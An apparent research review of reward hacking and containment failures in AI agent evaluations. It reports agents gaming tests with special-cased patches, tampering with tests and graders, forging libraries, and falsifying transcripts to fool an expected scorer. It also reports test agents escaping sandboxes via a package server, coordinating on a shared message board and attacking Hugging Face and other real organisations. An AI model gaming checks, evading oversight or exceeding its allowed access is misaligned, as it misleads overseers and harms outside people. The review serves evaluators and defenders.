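Claude Sonnet 4 attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and got passes on 14. On three of these, the only passing patches were copies of the official fix, which left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. A stronger attacker found many more:

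| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input from the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference solution, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

So the rate depends on both the attacker and the tests. The last row is closest to training, where the agent doesn't see the reference solution, although the attacker in that row still had the fail-to-pass tests.

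Some of the exploits are plainly fake fixes. One patch returns the exact text that a test expects for every input of a certain type, and another works only for the file names in the test. Others might be acceptable. In one task, the issue describes a problem with an empty list, and a passing patch handles only that case, while the official fix handles any empty collection. The right-hand column excludes many such cases, so it is safer to quote. The sample is also small and covers only two of the 12 repositories.

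These openings seem to raise real scores only modestly. Across 134 published sets of results, models' pass rates were 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that the attacker, Sonnet 5.5, could hack than on other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of that gap exists because tasks the attacker can pass at all are usually easier for other models too. When Rajan compared the hackable tasks only with others that the attacker could pass, a single run showed no clear difference (p = 0.09), but three runs combined did (p = 0.014).

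Repairing a benchmark doesn't necessarily strengthen its tests. When Dan and colleagues revised SWE-Bench Pro, they discarded 33 tasks with insufficient tests because their engineers did not write new tests. One of these tasks was to add a cache, but the tests covered only its error handling, so a cache that stored nothing would have passed. They added a check to the tests for only one of the 642 tasks they kept.

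Rajan then had Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of those tasks, once seeing only what the agent sees and once seeing the tests as well. This time an attack counted only if the patch failed an additional test that the reference solution passed. By this stricter rule, 23 tasks were hackable. One patch used a table of the 16 tested queries in place of a program that should rewrite search queries. Another implemented a security option that rejects only the two arguments used in the test. The true number of hackable tasks may be higher, because Rajan's checks couldn't settle whether the passing patches for 35 more tasks were hacks.

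The same attack succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, another set of repository tasks, and on 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. Rajan also corrupted the reference outputs of a science benchmark and submitted them to its graders, and 5 of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when another column of results was missing.

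### Wrong fixes on leaderboards and in training data

A hackable task does harm only if an agent submits a wrong patch. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches by five leading models on DeepSWE. About 40% gave a different result from the reference solution on at least one requirement in the instruction, but after several rounds of review by language models, only 12 patches (0.9%) counted as wrong.

*TestJack* (2026) reports far more wrong passes. In this audit, one model writes new tests from the task's instruction for each passing attempt, and a second model reviews them. According to Rajan, the audit rejects 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE. The two audits used different models and attempts, but 43.5% is so close to Rajan's 40% before review that their results may differ mostly because of which differences they count as errors. A reference solution often does things nobody asked for, so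 the high figure probably includes many acceptable patches. Rajan describes the 0.9% as a lower bound.

Training data contains wrong passes too. The developers of SWE-smith released 5,016 trajectories that they had used to train a model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept each one because its patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 patches whose code differed from the reference solution:

| Result | Patches | Share |
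|---|---|---|
| Different behavior on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Different behavior on an input from the issue | 169 | 19.4% |
| Wrong fix, according to Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 6.9% |

Opus reviewed only the 169 patches in the middle row, so it could clear those patches but not flag any others. It classified 91 of the differences as harmless (such as a change in the order of results) and 18 as unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference solution did.

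Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the same 169 cases without seeing those verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 fixes judged wrong and judged 32 more to be wrong, so the rate of wrong fixes is 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. All the reviewers were models from one company, so they could share a mistaken idea of what an issue requires, and no person checked any of the cases. It is more certain that the patches behave differently, because Rajan established this by running the code.

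Some wrong fixes look deliberate. One patch skips the data path that the test examines, and another detects the test's random numbers and returns stored answers. Others look careless, such as one that left a login service without two of its security checks.

A second pass over the rest of the data raised the total to 324 wrong fixes, or 6.5% of the 5,016 trajectories. Rates were lower in two other training sets, at 5.4% of 485 patches from R2E-Gym and 2.3% of 384 from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. In two of the nine wrong fixes from Open-SWE-Traces, the tests covered only unrelated changes from the same pull request, so a patch that did not address the issue got the full reward.

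### Why grading in the agent's sandbox fails

An agent that controls the machine running the tests can pass without doing the work, even if the tests are perfect. The original SWE-Bench Pro graded each attempt in the sandbox the agent had just used, and it restored the test files but not the programs that run them. Dan and colleagues wrote a scripted agent that got full marks without changing any source code, by replacing the program that runs the tests with one that reports success.

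*Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes training groups of agents with administrator rights in a shared sandbox, explains why inspecting the sandbox before grading is unreliable. The inspection depends on tools inside the sandbox, which an agent could have replaced with versions that hide its changes. Computing fingerprints of the tools doesn't help, because the program that computes them is in the same sandbox. Uploading a trusted inspection program doesn't help either, because the agent controls the shell that starts it.

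If every broken safeguard led to an error instead of a grade, an agent could avoid a bad grade by breaking a safeguard. This is a particular risk for trainers that replace an attempt after an infrastructure failure, as Sandman does.

Agents sometimes tamper with tests and graders. *The Verification Horizon* used an automated review to check training attempts by one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and found tampering with tests in 3.7% of attempts and with the grading software in 8.3%. Attempts that tampered with tests passed 47.3% of the time, and those that tampered with the grading software passed 41.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. Tampering brought no obvious advantage in these environments, which already had some protection, though agents may have tampered mainly on hard tasks.

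### Clean-container grading, step by step

The safer method is clean-container grading. Dan and colleagues do it as follows:

1. When the agent stops or runs out of time, the harness saves its changes to the repository as a patch.
2. The harness starts a fresh sandbox from the task's image and applies the patch there.
3. The grader restores every existing file that the hidden tests will change and deletes anything the agent put where the tests will create new files.
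4. It restores other test data that the agent changed, such as sample inputs and stored expected outputs. Six tasks have exceptions because their reference solutions change such files.
5. It removes any tests written by the agent that would conflict with the hidden ones.
6. It deletes compiled Python files and locks left behind by interrupted git commands.
7. It adds the hidden tests, runs the ones that decide the grade and reads the results.

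Steps 3 to 5 are necessary even in a fresh sandbox, because the patch can change test files. An earlier version of the benchmark only told agents not to edit tests.

Deleting compiled files prevents a false fail. Python stores a compiled copy of each source file and reuses it if the file's size and timestamp haven't changed. One agent set its edits aside and then restored them, which left an outdated compiled copy that still looked current. The grader then ran the old code instead of the repaired code.

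The agent may also have changed git's settings, which could hide an edit from the saved patch. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, therefore ignores the repository's own git settings when it saves the patch.

How much to copy from the agent depends on the task. *AutoformBench* (2026), whose tasks are mathematical proofs in the Lean programming language, copies only one file and one folder and takes everything else from a trusted original. The grader then checks that the agent has proved the required statement without adding assumptions, and a second, independent program checks the proof again. The second check seems worthwhile, since Rajan's attacker got a false Lean proof accepted on Terminal-Bench 4.1 by disabling part of the proof checker.

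*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) compares grading agents with grading programming competitions, where graders have long had to run untrusted code. Unlike a contestant, who submits a single program, an agent submits a whole machine that it has altered. The study's system, SplitBench, reduces that machine to a limited set of files, and its verdicts are meant to hold even if the agent knows exactly how the grading works.

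Grading in a separate sandbox doesn't suit every task. Harbor, a program for running agent evaluations, offers this option, but the grading sandbox receives only copied files, not running processes. If the task is to start a web server, for example, the agent has to save instructions for starting it, or the grader has to inspect the original machine.

### Forged libraries

Some agents in SWE-Bench Pro V2 built fake libraries outside their patches when they couldn't download real ones, and grading in a clean environment exposed the fakes. On three tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash edited the shared folder of Go libraries or invented the checksums that identify a genuine library. Claude Opus 5 and a model called Inkling each forged a version of a library with a false checksum.

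The agents may have forged the library only so they could run and test their code. A human developer without internet access might also write a temporary stand-in. The failing grade is still fair, because nobody else could use the patch without the forged library.

A clean sandbox wouldn't have caught a fake library inside the patch, so Dan and colleagues search patches for large new folders that imitate an outside library, settings that redirect the program to a local copy, and checksums of libraries that the image doesn't contain. A clean sandbox also can't detect a special-cased answer, because the answer is in the patch, which the sandbox is supposed to contain. Only better tests or a code review can show that the patch is wrong.

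The agent's code also runs during grading and can attack the grader then. In *Multi-step SWE*, a background process changed a reward this way. A restricted user account limits what the code can do, but *Avalon-M1* points out that such restrictions don't change what the code contains. Grading on the server that manages the environments would make tampering with the sandbox irrelevant, but it would also put the agent's code on the same server as the reference solutions.

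A grader that looks only at the final code can't tell how the agent produced it, so the Qwen team added a monitor to training. It reads each attempt's commands, network requests and edits, and penalizes steps that match a list of known shortcuts. A reviewing agent regularly checks new attempts and extends the list. On three versions of SWE-bench, the average share of attempts that passed and set off the monitor fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share that passed without setting it off rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. These figures rely on the same monitor, so a pass that used a shortcut it didn't recognize would be counted as honest.

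### When the grader is a language model

Some work has no practical set of tests, such as a web page that should look good and respond sensibly, or a large program written from a short description, which can have any internal structure. A language model can judge such work more flexibly than fixed tests can. *The Verification Horizon* argues that graders should be cheap enough to use in training, reflect what the user wants and resist manipulation, and that existing methods meet only two of these three requirements. Tests measure too little of what the user wants, model graders are easier to fool, and human experts cost too much.

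The Qwen team saw a model learn to fool its grader on web design tasks. When the grader read the code and looked at screenshots, the model wrote longer and longer code to get higher scores. The team then built a grader that plans clicks and key presses, has a browser carry them out, and judges recordings of the result along with the code. With this grader, code length stayed stable and the pages scored better on test tasks.

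A model grader can rank systems well and still judge individual pieces of work poorly. On 671 web-design tasks, Qwen's graders ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91. In head-to-head comparisons of individual results, they agreed with people only 34 to 41% of the time. Ties may explain part of the disagreement, but training depends on individual scores, so the high correlation alone doesn't show that the graders are reliable enough for training.

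For whole programs, the team used an agent as the grader. It turned the description into a checklist and inspected the code, and early versions made basic mistakes:

| What the grading agent did | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Read the code without running it, or wrote only a few simple tests | Plausible but incorrect code passed |
| Tested single functions but never the whole program | Programs that couldn't start got good scores |
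| Repaired the code before judging it | The grade hid real faults |
| Ran the tests that came with the submission | The submitted tests influenced the grade |
| Made excuses for failing tests | Known faults didn't lower the score |

The grader's accuracy was measured by how often it picked the best of up to four programs, as determined by the original project's tests. Better instructions raised this from 57.9% to 67.4%. Even more detailed instructions lowered it to 59.6%, apparently because the model couldn't follow so many rules. The best grading model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 70.4%. Programs it gave at least 8 points, the intended passing score, had an average test score of only 0.615 out of 1.

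Such grades can still help select training data. A model trained on 9,139 attempts that the grading agent had approved scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for one trained on the same number of random attempts. Training on all 19,050 available attempts gave a score of 24.8 but took more computing power.

A model grader's verdict shouldn't be final when running the code can settle the question. Rajan found that when a model judged that new tests would block known exploits, it was right in only 31 of the 61 cases that could be checked by running the tests.

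A model grader also reads text the agent wrote, some of which may be addressed to the grader. *sudo L7* marks test output as evidence so that the grader does not treat text imitating the grading instructions as real instructions. Its grader ignores instruction files the agent left in the project and gets the scoring criteria only after the agent has finished. The harness takes the grade directly from the grader's output rather than from a file the agent could have changed.

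## How often do agents take shortcuts?

Shortcuts are hard to count in ordinary runs because someone has to spot each one in a long trajectory and decide whether it counts as a shortcut. Researchers therefore build environments in which they know the shortcut in advance. Some researchers alter a task so that no honest attempt can pass. Others leave a shortcut available in a task that the agent could also complete honestly, and count the runs in which the agent takes it.

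### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used a language model to make the tests of existing tasks contradict the tasks' instructions. A "one-off" change replaces one expected value, so a test might require 5 where the instruction implies 4. A "conflicting" change keeps the correct test and adds a second one that requires a different result for the same input. The benchmark includes both versions of 349 repository tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 short programming problems. For the repository tasks, they discarded any change if the developers' own fix or an empty patch could pass the changed tests.

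The agents could read and edit the tests, but they had instructions not to change them and to stop if a test contradicted the task. An agent that passed had therefore almost certainly ignored its instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repository tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off short problems. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly rewrote the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that recognized the test or returned different outputs for the same input.

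Small changes to the environment greatly affected how often agents took shortcuts. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the rate fell to almost zero, though agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still tailor their code to the tests. Letting agents end the run by asking for human help cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Agents apparently took some of the shortcuts because they had no acceptable way to quit.

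### Shortcuts next to solvable tasks

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks that they could do honestly, such as searching logs, training a small model or speeding up a program. The openings resemble those in real evaluations. A neighboring folder may contain precomputed answers, for example, or a checker may look only at whether a report has the right fields. Fixed rules search each run's log for signs of a shortcut, and a separate grader checks the work on hidden data. Six of the 13 models show the range:

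| Model | Correct work | Shortcut rate | Shortcut rate on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero was then trained with reinforcement learning, while V3 learned mainly from examples. The gap between them suggests that reinforcement learning has an effect but doesn't isolate it, because their later training also differed in other ways.

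Thaman also removed many of the opportunities for shortcuts by restricting file access, protecting the grading files and checking intermediate steps. The average shortcut rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of correct work barely changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after).

The decimals in these results mean little. Each model did ten six-step instances of each type of task, so a single shortcut would be 1.7% of the 60 steps. Thaman reports rates as low as 0.4% for some types, which is hard to reconcile with that sample. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is still large enough to take seriously.

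Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, put the opening in the data. An agent repeatedly improves a prediction program and sees its score on a public test set. Prasad and colleagues then check the final program on a second set that the agent never sees. There are three tasks:

- The same entities (users or devices, say) appear in the training and public test data, so a program can look up an entity's usual value instead of predicting it.
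- Every row in the public test set has near-copies in the training data with the same answer.
- The labels are coin flips, so no honest program can expect to be right more than half the time.

None of these openings helps on the second test set. Two language models judged 1,258 runs by seven agents for reward hacking, and 57.1% of their verdicts were positive. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. By task, it was 82.5% on the one with shared entities, 72.5% on the one with near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips.

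A program can also record shortcuts without a judge. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted answer files, faulty rules and opponents' private instructions in text games such as Wordle, and logged every use. Twelve models took a planted shortcut in 17.2% of trajectories, averaged over the types of shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the method to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each sandbox had an extra folder containing the reference solution and the hidden tests, and a monitor recorded whether the agent opened them.

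### Does it help to tell agents not to?

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran each of five models under five levels of instruction:

| Model | No warning | Avoid any hacking vulnerability | Avoid an information leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
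| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For four of the models, a general warning roughly halved the rate and a specific ban nearly eliminated it. Gemini's rate fell only when the instruction named the forbidden files. It rose after the first warning, but that could be chance, since each model had one attempt per task at each level. The second column shows the most realistic case, because an evaluator who knew where the loophole was would close it.

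Prompt wording mattered even more in ImpossibleBench. On the conflicting versions of the short problems, a strict instruction to stop and report faulty tests reduced GPT-5's shortcut rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. The effect was much smaller on repository tasks, where GPT-5's rate was 66% under a looser instruction and 54% under the strict one.

Prasad and colleagues found the weakest effect. In half of their runs, they added a rule that a better score doesn't count if it depends on leaks, duplicates or shared entities. The average rate fell by 6.2 points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3, which may be chance. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it didn't help, and some agents submitted methods they had described as invalid.

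An agent can easily obey a ban on opening a folder, but to follow a rule about validity it has to recognize that its best result is worthless and discard it. This probably explains much of the difference. Evaluators shouldn't expect a general request for honest work to replace a secure environment.

### One model, three time horizons

Shortcuts can make a headline measurement almost meaningless. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, had this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

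In some runs, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The result depended on how it counted those runs:

| Runs with cheating count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
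|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest. A pass rate is less sensitive to how disputed runs are graded, since it can't change by more than their share of all runs. A time horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks, so changing the verdicts on those can shift the whole curve.

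None of the three methods solves the problem. Counting a shortcut as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which nobody knows because it didn't finish an honest attempt. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding attempts with shortcuts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the resulting numbers a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores to conclude that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

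### How far can the rates be trusted?

Planted openings may be easier to find than natural ones, which would make the rates too high. Roth, Samanta and colleagues tested this in Wordle by varying how well they hid the answer file. Qwen3.6 and Kimi K2.5 opened it in every run when the instruction gave its location, and never when they had to find it themselves. Before building their benchmark, Prasad and colleagues tried five agents on an existing research task with no planted opening. They saw no clear cheating, even after adding pressure and unrealistic targets.

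Agents also look for shortcuts where nobody has planted one. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models hard repository tasks in a sandbox with no network access and no later commits. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks. The study is small, and some of the searches it counts, such as listing installed packages, could be ordinary preparation. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, also found persistent attempts at shortcuts in an audit of 1,300 runs. None of the attempts it identified earned a reward. Rates measured with planted shortcuts may not apply when none are planted.

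Detecting shortcuts by file access gives only a lower bound on how often agents take them, because an agent that exploits some other weakness counts as honest. It can also overstate cheating, because opening a file doesn't prove an intention to cheat. The note in the planted Terminal-Bench folder describes the contents but doesn't forbid reading them, so the agents in the "no warning" column broke no explicit rule. In one of those runs, Claude Opus 5 reported at the end that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. That run is still a poor measure of ability, but the agent's behavior was far from deceptive.

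A model judge can also mistake ordinary work for a shortcut. Using an entity's past values to predict its next one is a standard statistical method, and it makes sense if the program will be used on the same entities again. Prasad and colleagues' judges could call this reward hacking even if the agent had only optimized the score it was given. The 54.0% from runs with the validity rule is more convincing than the overall 57.1%, because that rule explicitly mentions shared entities and duplicates. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, but they had the same instructions and could make the same mistake. Each judge agreed with the human verdict on 19 of the 25 mostly difficult cases that people also judged.

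Models used as judges also miss shortcuts. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models review runs that had passed impossible repository tasks, the reviewers caught the shortcut in only 42 to 65% of them. In one case, the agent said its code was needed for compatibility with older versions, and the reviewer accepted the excuse.

### Do stronger models take more shortcuts?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally take more shortcuts, but the newer Claude models in their test took fewer than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Thaman's results don't support a general rule either. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 did almost equally well on the tasks, yet one had a shortcut rate of 0% and the other 11.8%. Across all 13 models, the correlation between correct work and shortcuts is only about 0.26, which is too weak to mean much in such a small group. In the text games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had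 the highest win rate without shortcuts and took fewer shortcuts than most models. However, Cursor found that newer models look up more answers than older ones, which supports Zhong and colleagues' conclusion.

How a developer trains a model therefore seems to matter at least as much as the model's ability. A single ranking of models by honesty would be misleading, because the order changes from test to test. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni also ran four of the models they tested on two other benchmarks. The models took shortcuts on 78 to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, but on at most 2% in EvilGenie, another coding test. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four on the Terminal-Bench tasks and the lowest on ImpossibleBench.

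The studies also disagree about difficult tasks. Thaman, Gui and both studies with planted files found more shortcuts on harder tasks, while Zhong and colleagues found more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Differences in study design may explain this. When a task can be solved honestly, a shortcut becomes more attractive as the task gets harder. But an agent can pass an impossible task only by getting around the faulty test, which may require understanding the code fairly well.

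Most real tasks have an honest solution, so the first pattern is probably the better guide for evaluators. None of Thaman's 13 models took shortcuts less often on the harder versions, and the two models that took none on the standard tasks took some on the harder ones. A low rate of shortcuts on easy tasks is weak evidence about how agents behave on the long, difficult ones that developers now give them.

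## What happened when test agents reached real systems?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then found that agents in their tests had also acted against real people and companies. To measure the models' full hacking ability, all three organizations had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Containment therefore depended mostly on the test environment, and each organization had made a wrong assumption about its environment.

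### OpenAI's hacking test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives the agent a program with a known security flaw, and the agent must use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions rule out any other method. Some of the flaws can't be used to get the flag, and the benchmark's developers estimate that this makes 30 to 40% of the tasks impossible. In an August 2026 technical report on the incident, OpenAI counts 198 tasks (22%) that no model has ever solved.

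The sandboxes had no direct internet access. Agents got software from a package server inside OpenAI's network, and OpenAI assumed that the server would give them only packages. But the server had security flaws that nobody knew about, and agents used those flaws to reach the internet. Many sandboxes shared the server, so agents could also leave messages there for one another. Deleting a sandbox at the end of a rollout didn't delete those messages.

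### Two months of warnings

The first signs came during training on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which its sandbox couldn't reach. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent tried to get online by attacking the package server, but failed. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file, and such notes gradually grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.

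On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights on the package server. An alert the next day led staff to this evaluation, and they saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents made the server unavailable. OpenAI then discovered the break-in, rebuilt the server and blocked the flaws it had found, but the leaders of its incident response still weren't aware of the message board and its importance.

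Testing resumed on 7 July. A day later, agents were online again and had started a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. That seems fair, and OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the following days from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95%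 of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of this. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had never set up such a check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool it. Some tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, and others tried to falsify their transcripts. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would help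 the other agents.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked from other ExploitGym runs stored at Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to copy, and Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation in July. The two accounts overlap, since agents did ask for benchmark material and downloaded private files from CyberGym, a similar benchmark. But Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits the main attack better, because many of the attacking agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution.

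The agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Even so, over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in, partly because they were inclined to help their "peers".

Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time. They also can't rule out that it misled them, since it took part in the attack. The counts of messages and agents are probably more reliable than the explanations of motive, which required more interpretation.

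### The damage and OpenAI's response

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems. Less than 13 hours after gaining control of one worker, they had administrator access in several clusters. They took passwords and access keys, copied private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They changed one repository, but the change never reached the live service. Outside Hugging Face, they misused an account at another company and took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service.

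OpenAI didn't stop the attack. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later. OpenAI connected the agents to the break-in only on 20 July, after agents had also taken control of part of its research infrastructure and set off an alert.

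OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym, removed the package server from its research sandboxes and, at first, cut off all their outgoing traffic. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It also made microVMs mandatory for these sandboxes. MicroVMs address part of the problem, since one agent had gained full control of the virtual machine that its sandbox ran on. But that agent couldn't get online through the network filter and got out through the package server instead.

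OpenAI also now uses a model to monitor agents' reasoning and actions during training and evaluation, and plans to cover every job in which a model has tools. Serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but an attack is easier to detect when one already knows what it looks like. The staff who got the alert on 27 June also identified the right evaluation and let it continue, so the 30-minute rule may matter more than better alerts.

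### Anthropic's machines were online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations in six of those runs. The tests used environments from Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers. The prompts told the agents that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines online.

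| Model | Runs | What it did | How it reacted to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials from a company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company | Decided it was still in a simulation |
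| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

The false statement in the prompt made matters worse by giving the agents a reason to treat real systems as fake. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then dismissed that possibility, partly because the machines' clocks showed the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the scene was staged.

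Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is reasonable for an agent that believed its prompt, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognized in all four runs that the system was real and carried on. Only the newest model stopped, though Anthropic rightly warns that three incidents are too few to show whether newer models behave better.

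The first incidents date from April. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic could reach had noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It plans to monitor evaluations more closely and check its vendors' environments more rigorously. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions a temporary halt in training, though an AI system wrote that summary.

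### AISI gave its agents the internet on purpose

In the case described in AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI intentionally gave agents internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It did not expect them to use the connection against people outside the test.

AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Agents took 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

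Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). That rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would do such things, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for other agents, and later agents found and used them. A faulty prompt also led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The prompt can't fully explain the violations, since agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed.

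The behavior began on 25 July and set off an alert on 28 July, after which AISI ended all the runs within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because there was no monitoring of the evaluation itself, a gap that Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also points out. AISI is now adding finer limits on network access and live monitoring that can block actions. It will also check that each task's intended solution works and require a reason for any internet access.

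### Testing isolation from the inside

A sandbox's intended network settings may not match its actual network access. Irregular's machines were online although the prompt described them as offline, and Sandman's mislabeled pods had the same fault. An operator can find out whether a sandbox is isolated only by starting one with the same image and settings as the planned run and trying to make forbidden connections from inside it. If any connection succeeds, the run should not start. This test would probably have exposed the fault in Anthropic's evaluations before any agent did.

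It might not have helped at OpenAI, where the sandboxes really had no direct internet connection. Any service that a sandbox can reach is part of its boundary, and a service with its own internet access is a possible way out. OpenAI is now isolating or replacing such services, adding a second network barrier outside the sandbox, and using its own models to look for weaknesses. For many tasks, a read-only package store with no outside connection would be simpler, and agents couldn't get online through it or leave messages in it.

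Here too, instructions helped only partly. In early experiments, OpenAI found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they had the harness and system prompt from its public products. But hundreds of agents ignored ExploitGym's existing instructions, which had already ruled out other methods.

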